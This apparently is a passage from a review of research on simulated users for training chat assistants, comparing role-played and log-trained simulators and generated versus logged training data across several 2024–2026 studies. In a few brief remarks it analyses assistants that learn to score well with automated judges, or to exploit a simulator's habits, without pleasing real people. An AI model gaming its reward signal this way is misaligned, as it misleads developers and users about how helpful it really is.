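Using a larger model to role-play the user made little difference in Suh and colleagues' experiments. When they replaced the model behind their best role-played user with the newer Qwen3 at 14 and 32 billion parameters, the resulting assistants met 57.5% and 59.2% of the requirements, compared with 57.7% before. Assistants trained against log-trained users of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%.

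Role-played users may also benefit slightly from size, so the paper's conclusion that only log-trained users do is a little too strong. The assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter role-played user beat the one trained with the 14-billion version of the same model in 53.3% of comparisons, with a 95% interval of about 50.6% to 56.0%. The log-trained users' advantage also came almost entirely from the largest model. Still, even the smallest log-trained user produced an assistant that met more requirements than the one trained with the largest role-played user.

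Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger model writes more fluently when prompted but no more like a person, whereas fine-tuning lets it imitate people more closely. Larger simulated users trained on real logs did predict real messages better, but most of that improvement came between 7 and 14 billion parameters, where the assistant trained against them hardly changed. Other measures of realism were equally inconsistent guides to assistant quality, which roughly tracked how well the simulator judged when to end the conversation but not how it used capital letters.

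### Practice partners and strangers

Each assistant also talked to the simulators it had not trained with. The scores below are from the training judges, on a 0–100 scale. The "later logs" user is a simulator trained on a newer WildChat collection, in which people mostly talked to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini.

| User in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-played | Trained with role-played, real opening | Trained with role-played, personalities | Trained with log-trained |
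|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-played, real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-played, personalities | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Log-trained | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Log-trained, later logs | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The two assistants score 88.5 and 88.7 with the simplest role-played user, but they are 9.6 points apart with the log-trained user. Developers commonly test an assistant with the same simulator they used to train it, so they can easily miss the gap.

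The gap also grew with conversation length when the log-trained user did the testing. Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with that user and the one trained with role-played follow-ups to real openings. Both scored lower in longer conversations, but the score of the one trained with role-played follow-ups fell faster. When the role-played user did the testing, the gap stayed about the same at every length.

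One likely reason is that longer conversations are more likely to include an unfamiliar message. If a fifth of real follow-ups were of a kind missing from training, 59% of conversations would contain at least one after four follow-ups. A poor reply to such a message can then take the conversation further from what the assistant was trained on. But each average covers conversations that ended at a given length, and the long ones may involve harder requests.

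### Five turns with real people

For the user study, Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two unnamed assistants, whose replies appeared side by side. At every turn, they picked the better reply and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply. Each conversation lasted at least five turns.

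| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the simplest role-played user, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the log-trained user, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the log-trained user, against trained with the simplest role-played user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

This preference is moderate, since people still chose the untrained assistant over the best one about four times in ten. Some found the replies of the assistant trained with the log-trained user too long or too literary, though others called them more personal and natural.

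The 50.6% leaves open whether role-played practice helps. Measured from 50%, it is 7% of the gain from the log-trained user, but the uncertainty in the 50.6% alone allows anything from −43% to 60%. The result is stronger evidence against the automatic scores. With the log-trained user as the tester, the judges had scored the role-play-trained assistant 12 points above the untrained one, but people hardly noticed an improvement. The assistant may have learned to score well with the judges, which were also used in training.

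One serious objection to the WildBench results is that the benchmark and the log-trained user's training data both come from WildChat, so the assistant may have trained with a simulation of the same sort of people who wrote the test. The study's participants were a separate group who chose their own topics from a list and judged the replies themselves, so a shared data source can't explain their preference.

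The human comparison leaves other doubts. Participants compared the best assistant only with the one trained with the simplest role-played user, which had invented even its opening messages. Giving the role-played user real openings and personalities closed about half of the gap between those two assistants on WildBench, and it might have done the same in the human comparison. Participants also saw both assistants continue from the same conversation, so neither assistant guided a whole conversation on its own.

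The assistants were also tiny by current standards. A stronger one might already cope with users who write terse, untidy messages, or it might be better at exploiting a role-played user's habits. Suh and colleagues trained each combination of simulator and assistant only once, so chance variation in training could explain some of the smaller differences.

### Large gaps in writing and none in mathematics

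On WildBench's creative writing tasks, the assistant trained with the log-trained user met 12.9 points more of the requirements than the one trained with the simplest role-played user. The gap was 11.8 points in role playing and 10.2 in editing. Suh and colleagues found no significant difference in mathematics or in coding and debugging.

They suggest that success on a task with a correct answer depends mainly on whether the assistant can solve it, while success in writing a story depends on what the particular user wants. The results for individual requirements fit that explanation. Training with the log-trained user improved specific detail, clarity and cultural sensitivity over the untrained assistant, but had no significant effect on numerical accuracy or working code.

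The reward probably contributed as well, because the judges scored how helpful a conversation was, and no program ran the code or checked the arithmetic. WildBench also tests only the final reply, so the assistant can't ask for a missing number. The earlier tests with UserLM showed that a user who leaves out details can sharply lower an assistant's results in mathematics. Training with realistic users might therefore help with mathematics in a test where the assistant has to find out what is missing.

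### Agents that use tools

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage for agents that carry out tasks with software tools. They built a simulated user from human conversations and people's notes on why they had written each message, then trained it further on 13 realistic behaviours, such as refusing to answer a clarifying question. Across eight training environments, agents trained with this user did better than agents trained with a prompted GPT-5.5. The advantage held with all nine simulated users that neither agent had encountered in training. These test users were all models, so a study with people is still needed.

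Making a role-played user more difficult isn't enough. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, replaced random sentences in a simulated customer's replies with "[inaudible]". Here is how often a 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded when the test masked 40% of the sentences.

| Training | Retail tasks | Booking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete replies | 41.2% | 74.6% |
| 40% of sentences masked | 39.2% | 74.8% |

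Practising under the test conditions did not improve the agent, and neither did a prompt that made it ask questions five times as often. This may be partly because training gave every reply in a conversation the same credit. When Bao and colleagues credited replies individually, practice with masked sentences began to help on the booking tasks. The sentences were also masked at random, whereas real people's omissions probably follow patterns that an assistant can learn.

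Their experiments also show how much luck can matter. Three training runs with the same settings differed by as much as 6.1 points.

### Logs from older assistants

A simulated user trained on logs learns how people react to the assistants in those logs. The main simulator in Suh and colleagues' study was trained on conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. If those assistants often stopped halfway through a long answer, and people got used to typing "continue", the simulator might type it after a complete answer too. The problem can grow during the new assistant's training, because the assistant keeps changing and may start giving replies that get a good reaction only from the simulator.

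The test with later logs is partly reassuring, since the assistant trained on reactions to old models did well with a simulated user trained on reactions to newer ones. But it doesn't show that a simulated user trained on the older reactions reacts to a new assistant as a person would.

Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *ConvApparel*. They collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with one of two assistants. One was helpful, while the other was instructed to be confusing and searched a poorly indexed catalogue. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and rated how they had felt at every turn.

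The researchers fine-tuned a simulator only on conversations with the good assistant. When it talked to the bad one, it showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people did. A prompted model given three similar real conversations as examples also adapted. In a shorter article on *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) report that a model given only behavioural instructions remained polite and patient. So logs of a good assistant can help a simulator react to a bad one, even without fine-tuning.

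This is a fairly easy test, because almost anyone would get annoyed with an assistant that misunderstands them. Assistants are supposed to improve during training, but Meshi and colleagues tested the change from a bad assistant to a better one only with the model given examples, because they had too few conversations with the bad assistant for fine-tuning. A model rated frustration from the transcripts, and its ratings matched participants' own reports only weakly, although human observers did no better. The adapted simulators also did not pass for people. A classifier gave their conversations an average 0.4% chance of being human.

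Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, extended the clothes-shopping data to more assistants and found a case where the standard method fails. That method gives the simulator a description of the user, written by a model that has read the whole conversation. They trained simulators on conversations with nine assistants and tested them with four others, including an extremely terse one.

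| User talking to the terse assistant | Words per message | Negative messages |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 11.7 | 11.9% |
| Standard recipe | 25.4 | 26.8% |
| Standard recipe, plus the assistant's instructions | 13.2 | 16.4% |
| State of mind updated at each turn | 14.1 | 18.2% |
| Updated state, plus the assistant's instructions | 11.8 | 12.2% |

The description is a problem because it partly reflects the old assistant's behaviour. Suppose one product satisfies 80% of customers and another satisfies 20%, and the old assistant recommended each half the time, so half of the logged customers were satisfied. A new assistant that always recommends the better product would satisfy 80% of real people. But if the simulator receives the labels "satisfied" and "unsatisfied" in their old proportions, half of the simulated customers will still be satisfied, however good the new assistant is.

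The simulated user that Suh and colleagues trained on logs may have a mild form of this problem, since a model summarised its goals from complete conversations. But a general goal such as "convert a website into a PDF" reveals much less about how the conversation went than "ends up frustrated" does.

Tennenholtz and colleagues avoid the leak by having the simulator write a short description of the user's current state before each message, based only on the conversation so far. Giving the simulator the new assistant's instructions also helps, as the table shows, and neither remedy requires new logs.

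Suh and colleagues propose starting from a real conversation and simulating only the next turn or two, so that errors have fewer turns to build up. But an assistant trained this way may never learn to ask a question that only helps three turns later. They also suggest periodically collecting fresh logs and retraining the simulator, which brings back some of the cost that simulation was meant to save.

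### Simulated users that rate the assistant

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, by Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), also gives the simulated user a hidden state, but uses it to replace the judge. Before each message after the first, the simulator writes a private thought, a rating from 1 to 5, whether the assistant followed the instructions, and whether the user will criticise, praise or carry on. The training examples pair real WildChat users' messages with hidden states that Gemini 3.1 Pro generated by reading those messages.

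With a 12-billion-parameter simulator, the hidden states raised a score for human-like wording from 0.77 to 0.86, compared with 0.51 for a prompted model. They didn't improve the timing of complaints, where the F1 score fell from 74.4% to 73.0%. In a separate set of 909 conversations, the ratings correlated at 0.40 with those of real people, compared with 0.30 for the prompted model, so they are useful but far from a substitute for asking users.

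The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with smaller simulators and tested it on WildBench. This partly repeats Suh and colleagues' experiment.

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 28.8% |
| Prompted | Judge model | 39.8% |
| Prompted | Its own ratings | 40.5% |
| Log-trained | Judge model | 40.6% |
| Log-trained with hidden states | Judge model | 41.1% |
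| Log-trained with hidden states | Its own ratings | 41.4% |

Using the simulator's own ratings cut the computation for training by more than half. Training against the log-trained users again gave better results, but only slightly. With the same judge, training against the prompted user produced 93% of the gain from training against the plain log-trained one. In Suh and colleagues' experiment with an assistant of the same size, the figure for a role-played user with real openings was 46%.

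Several differences could explain this. The conversations had only three turns, which gives an unrealistic user less time to mislead the assistant. The simulators had 4 billion parameters instead of 14 billion, and the judge scored each reply separately. The result could also be due to chance, because the published spreads come from repeatedly testing one trained assistant, not from repeating the training.

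The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of simulated user. Replacing the 14-billion-parameter judge with a 3-billion-parameter one lowered the score of the assistant trained with the prompted user from 39.8% to 32.5%. This 7.3-point drop is several times larger than any difference between simulated users in the table.

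## Where generated data match or beat logged data

A logged chat contains a person's requests and a model's answers. A developer can train an assistant on both, keep the requests and replace the answers, or have a model write everything. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) tried all three in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*.

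### Human requests with model-written answers

The researchers took the first message from each conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chats between people and 25 language models. After they removed toxic conversations and duplicates, about 454,000 requests remained. They discarded the original answers and had a newer model, Llama-3.1-405B or Gemma-2-27B, write new ones.

They compared the result with Magpie, a family of data sets in which a model writes both the requests and the answers. Chat models are trained on text in which a marker opens each user's turn. To make Magpie, researchers gave a model only this marker, so it continued by writing a request, which it then answered.

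Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on equal numbers of examples from each source. They tested it on MT-Bench, which uses GPT-4 to score answers from 1 to 10 across 80 conversations.

| Examples | Model that wrote the answers | Human requests | Magpie requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,052 | Llama-3.1-405B for both | 6.20 | 5.61 |
| 200,000 | Gemma-2-27B for both | 6.50 | 5.82 |
| 300,000 | Llama-3.1-405B for human requests, Llama-3.1-70B for Magpie | 6.54 | 6.40 |

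When the same model wrote the answers for both sets, models fine-tuned on human requests scored 0.59 and 0.68 points higher than those fine-tuned on generated requests. The lead shrank to 0.14 points against a version of Magpie with longer conversations, even though a smaller model had written Magpie's answers. So the size of the gap depends a good deal on how the generated set was made.

The comparisons with equal numbers of examples also aren't perfectly matched. To shrink their own set, the researchers kept the examples with the highest quality scores, which for the smallest test meant the best 11%. Such selection can help, as when the best 200,000 examples with Gemma's answers trained a slightly better model than the full set (6.50 against 6.40). Magpie also filtered its data, but perhaps less strictly.

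Training on human requests also gave higher scores with two of the three other base models. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, which scored 6.85 with the longer Magpie conversations and 6.49 with human requests. With human requests, it scored higher on the first turn of the test but much lower on the second. Ma and colleagues point out that their human-request examples have only one turn, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the other base models did better on the second turn with the human data.

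Replacing the answers made the largest difference. Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.10 when trained on the logs with their original answers, 4.15 when the researchers picked the best answer to each repeated request, and 6.82 when Llama-3.1-405B wrote the answers. That gain of about 2.7 points is roughly four times the gain from replacing Magpie's requests with human ones.

The useful part of these logs was what people wrote. The answers came from 2023 assistants, a handicap that logs of a strong current assistant wouldn't have. The researchers also discarded everything people wrote after the first answer, so the experiment didn't measure how useful their follow-ups and complaints are.

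### Rewriting a log to predict the next message

Some chat products suggest messages the user may want to send next. *LLM-Driven Preference Data Synthesis for Proactive Prediction of the Next User Utterance* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) describes ProUtt, a method for generating training data for this task. It starts from real conversations in LMSYS and in CrossWOZ, a Chinese collection of task-oriented dialogues.

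In one conversation, a person had a chatbot retell a story about a rhinoceros in the first person, then asked for it in the second person. ProUtt turns an exchange like this into a training example in four steps.

1. A language model, Doubao-1.5-Pro, reads the conversation up to the chatbot's reply and arranges the user's aims in a tree.
2. It reasons about whether the next message will be a statement, an instruction or a question, and proposes four messages. Two continue the current topic and two open a new one.
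3. A judge model compares the proposals with the message the person really sent. If the best one scores at least 0.8 out of 1, the reasoning becomes a good example. If none scores above 0.3, it becomes a bad one, and the generator writes a good version using the aim behind the real message.
4. Where a bad example is missing, the generator makes one from something the person asked for later in the conversation.

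For the rhinoceros story, the good example suggests a formal style, the second person, a summary and a translation. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on sets of about 2,000 examples, first on the good examples and then on pairs of good and bad examples. The table gives the judge's scores out of 100 for some of the methods they compared.

| Method | LMSYS | ShareGPT | WildChat | CrossWOZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
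| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 45.7 | 46.4 | 38.5 | 37.7 |
| Socratic, a simulator trained to write users' messages | 49.5 | 32.4 | 39.4 | 40.9 |
| Baize, another way of generating data | 55.1 | 46.3 | 48.5 | 46.1 |
| ProUtt | 61.0 | 52.7 | 52.2 | 51.2 |

ProUtt did best everywhere, including on ShareGPT and WildChat, which supplied none of its training data. Its lead over Socratic doesn't show that generated data beat real messages, because Wang and colleagues rebuilt Socratic themselves without specifying which conversations they trained it on. They used the published implementation of a second simulator, USP. Baize and the other two data-generation methods started from the same real dialogues as ProUtt, so those comparisons are between ways of generating data.

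The number of guesses may matter too. ProUtt's score on each test item is the best of its four suggestions. The prompted models and the other data-generation methods also got four, but the researchers don't state how many the simulators got. If each guess had a 20% chance of being right, four independent guesses would have a 59% chance of including at least one right answer.

Doubao-1.5-Pro was both the generator and the default judge, which could favour ProUtt. But human annotators also preferred ProUtt's predictions in direct comparisons and agreed with the judge more than 80% of the time. ProUtt's advantage is smaller on embedding similarity, and Socratic is very slightly ahead on CrossWOZ.

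ProUtt shows that a rewritten log can be useful for making suggestions. It uses the real next message to decide which examples are good, much as the model-written reasons for shoppers' actions were based on actions the shoppers really took. The rewriting deliberately removes personal wording. ProUtt tends to use a place's full name where a person would write "there", which makes the suggestion clearer but the simulated user less realistic.

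A matched test would run ProUtt once on real conversations and once on model-generated ones, then compare the two trained models on real users' messages.

### When fine-tuning on real logs isn't enough

Shaikh and colleagues had plenty of real data, the month of phone use that NAPsack had captioned, but they found that ordinary fine-tuning on it helped little. For each of the 20 people, they trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two weeks of actions and tested it on the fourth week. The model read 16 actions and predicted the next eight, and a judge model scored the match from 0 to 1. Two of the researchers also compared predictions in pairs.

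| Method | Judge's score | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prompted | 0.18 | 33.0% |
| Qwen, prompted with similar past events | 0.20 | 45.0% |
| Qwen, SFT on the person's logs | 0.21 | 29.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, prompted | 0.26 | 55.0% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, prompted with similar past events | 0.27 | 58.5% |
| Qwen, trained with LongNAP | 0.38 | 79.0% |

LongNAP, the researchers' own method, beat SFT on real logs by 79% and the best prompted model by 39%. The best prompted model was Gemini, which is stronger than the Qwen model used for SFT, so these percentages don't show that SFT was worse than no training. In the judge model's scores, SFT was slightly better than prompting the same Qwen model. Human judges ranked SFT last, but the gap between it and plain prompting was within the margin of error.

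LongNAP predicts a person's next actions in two stages. Suppose a researcher has just opened harsh reviews of a paper. The model first writes a short note on what may be going on and uses that note to search a memory of the researcher's past activity and its own earlier reasoning. The search might return notes that the researcher puts off writing and prefers to reach colleagues on Slack. The model then revises its reasoning and predicts that the researcher will check the experiments and message the coauthors.

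During training, the model makes four attempts at each prediction, and the judge's scores are the reward for reinforcement learning. The reasoning from the best attempt goes into the memory. Training follows the order of the logs, so the memory grows as it would in use.

Shaikh and colleagues argue that weights are a poor place to store facts about one person's life. A meeting at 2 p.m. may appear in the log only once, and the model needs to use it immediately, without waiting for another round of training. One participant's results fit this explanation well, because repetitive habits are easier to learn through weights. This person used the phone almost exclusively for online surveys, and SFT raised the score from 0.20 to 0.40, close to LongNAP's 0.46.

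Memory accounts for only part of LongNAP's advantage, however. On five of the participants, the full method scored 0.38, while SFT averaged about 0.20. LongNAP scored 0.32 without the search and 0.30 without the written reasoning, so removing either one left more than half of its lead over SFT.

Some of LongNAP's remaining advantage over SFT may come from the training target. SFT trains the model to reproduce one exact sequence of captions, whereas LongNAP's reward gives partial credit for near misses. The same judge produces both the reward and the test score, so LongNAP was also optimized for the metric used to test it. Human comparisons suggest that its advantage is real, but the two people who made them had helped build LongNAP.

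When LongNAP was trained on ten people and tested on five others, it beat the best prompted Gemini by 13%, a smaller lead than the personal version had. Even the personal version scored 0.5 or more on only 17% of its predictions. A score of 0.5 means that the main activity is right but details or order may be wrong.

The study includes no generated users, so it is not evidence for them. But it affects how to read the matched comparisons in earlier sections, because nearly all of them used SFT. The same real logs yielded 0.21 with one training method and 0.38 with another, so comparisons that use SFT may understate how useful real logs can be. A better method might also help generated logs, though a memory of an invented person's habits would be of little use for predicting a real person.

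### Requests that start from a web page

Models that generate requests without source material tend to write repetitive ones. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, started from real web pages. A model is given a page, describes a possible reader and their reason for reading it, and writes the request that person would make. From a page about genetic tests on thyroid samples, it generated a request from an imagined medical researcher asking how to design a more reliable diagnostic tool.

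Examples from existing chats guide the generator. The researchers collected 1.92 million conversations, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 29,000 requests that met all seven of their criteria, such as specificity and complexity. They call this set RealQuestions and the million generated requests SynthQuestions. The name RealQuestions is slightly inaccurate, because one of the set's seven sources, UltraChat, consists of model-written conversations.

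The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on several sets and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 judges the answers.

| Training data | Size of the set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 652,000 conversations | 14.62 |
| RealQuestions | 29,000 requests | 16.77 |
| SynthQuestions, full set | 1 million requests | 18.87 |
| SynthQuestions, subset | 100,000 requests | 15.63 |
| Generated without web pages | 100,000 requests | 10.64–10.85 |

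The full generated set beat RealQuestions by about two points, but it contained more than 30 times as many requests. At 100,000 requests, generated data still trailed the 29,000 mostly human ones. The result favours generated data when developers can make far more of it, as they often can, but it is weak evidence of each example's value. The comparison with WildChat is harder to interpret because WildChat's answers may come from different models.

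The web pages helped. Without them, the score fell by about five points, even though the researchers used a larger model to write the requests that weren't based on web pages. Accuracy on GSM8K maths questions fell from 58.3% to about 45%. The missing web pages may not explain the whole drop, because Zhu and colleagues describe scoring and filtering only for requests based on web pages.

Web pages can make generated requests more varied by supplying facts and topics, but they don't show how real readers would phrase a request or that most readers would ask nothing.

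### Generated text fitted to private data

The most useful logs often contain sensitive information that a developer shouldn't read. *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (Yu, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) found at least a thousand pieces of sensitive text in about 12,000 published chatbot requests, although the publishers had tried to remove personal information. Hired annotators normally read such requests during development, and a model trained on the requests may later repeat them.

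The researchers instead trained a generator on the real requests and used only its output. Their guarantee is *differential privacy*, which limits how much any single record can affect the result. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ by one request, M the random training procedure, and S any set of possible outcomes. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

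A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. To meet the guarantee, the training procedure limits each example's effect on the weights and adds random noise.

Yu and colleagues report ε = 5.98 and δ = 0.0000005. Since e^5.98 is about 395, an outcome with a 0.1% chance without your request in the training data could have up to about a 40% chance with it. That is the worst case the guarantee allows, and real attacks usually achieve much less. In their tests, generators trained without differential privacy repeated training examples, while those trained with it did not. The guarantee covers one request, so it is weaker for someone who contributed many.

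Researchers trained a generator on 180,000 requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M and used it to produce a million new ones. Noise added to protect privacy had distorted the mix of topics, so they sorted the generated requests into 1,000 groups, counted how many real requests belonged in each, added noise to the counts, and kept about 310,000 generated requests in matching proportions. This correction raised ε, the measure of privacy loss, only from 5.94 to 5.98. It improved a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate by 8.6% relative to training on the uncorrected set.

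Yu and colleagues' final generated data gave results comparable to those from real requests, both in supervised fine-tuning and in reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues used real requests from the same collection and found them better than requests generated with Magpie. The most likely reason for the difference is that Yu and colleagues' generator learned from 180,000 real requests and then had its mix of topics corrected to match them, whereas Magpie's requests come from a model's general tendencies. The studies also used different models and tests, so this explanation still needs to be tested in a direct comparison.

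Google uses generated text for Gboard, its phone keyboard, where a small model with about 6 million parameters predicts the next word. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, tried to improve this model's first stage of training without looking at anyone's typing. They prompted a large model, PaLM 2-S, to do three jobs:

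- pick out web text on subjects that people might discuss on their phones;
- turn some of that text into chats;
- invent chats from an age, a gender, an app, a time, a recipient and a topic.

About 30 million invented conversations contained only 79.3% of the words in the keyboard's vocabulary, whereas chats based on web text contained 99.0%. A model trained on all the chats together did worse than one trained on the selected web text alone. Combining the chats with the selected web text worked best. In tests on real typing on people's phones, the combined set raised next-word accuracy over ordinary web text by a relative 22.8% in the United States and 19.0% in India. For example, an accuracy of 10% would become about 12.3% in the United States.

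Chats made up only about 17% of that best set by size. The rest was web text that the model had selected but not written. The 22.8% therefore mostly reflects text selection, and it is measured against ordinary web text, not logs.

Google then trained the keyboard model on real typing through *federated learning* with differential privacy. In federated learning, each phone trains the model on its own data and sends back only the changes. The better first stage helped this training converge faster and reach slightly higher accuracy. In *Synthetic and federated*, Xu and Zhang (2025) still call training on user data "critical" before these small models are deployed.

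Gboard's proofreading feature uses real typing to adjust its generated training data, but not as training text. In *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to generate pairs of faulty and corrected sentences. A small model trained privately on people's phones then scored how typical each example was of real typing. The researchers weighted each pair by combining these scores with a handful of live test results. Xu and Zhang report that this improved the proofreading model but give no figure.

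Apple's *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a similar idea for email summaries. A language model writes emails on many topics, such as an invitation to play tennis. Apple sends numerical representations of them to devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device checks which generated email is closest to a few recent real ones and sends back its choice with random noise added. Apple learns which emails are chosen most often overall, but not which one any device chose. It can then generate variations on the most chosen emails, perhaps replacing tennis with football, and repeat the process.

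Apple gives no accuracy results, so it is unclear how much the voting helps. Votes can only choose among emails the generator has already written, so if it never writes the three-word replies common in real inboxes, voting cannot add them.

### What separates these cases from those where logs won

Whether generated data can beat logged data depends most clearly on whether the model is being trained to answer people or to predict them. A strong model can write better answers than the assistant in the log. Generated data can also help a model predict a person's next action, by adding situations the log lacks or making up for a shortage of examples, but it can't be a more accurate record of what people do.

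The other main difference is how much the generator learns from real people. Models became slightly worse after training on programmers' sessions that a model had written from a job title and a list of technologies. Re-enacted shopping sessions, which followed real ones step by step, worked as well as the originals for predicting a purchase. In these re-enactments, as with Yu and colleagues' private generator, a model wrote the final text, but much of the information still came from logs.

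Developers may therefore not need to store logs or show them to annotators, but they will probably still need some information about real user behaviour, even if only a noisy count of topics.

Generated data look best when real examples are few or when the generated set can be many times larger, as with the million requests based on web pages. They also work well as a first stage before real data, as they did for Gboard and the programmers. For tasks with a checkable answer, the source of the user data may matter less, as the earlier results in mathematics and coding suggested.

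To break this pattern, a generator with no access to users' records would have to produce data that predict what people do better than an equal number of logs. ProUtt does not qualify, because its generator could check against the real next message.
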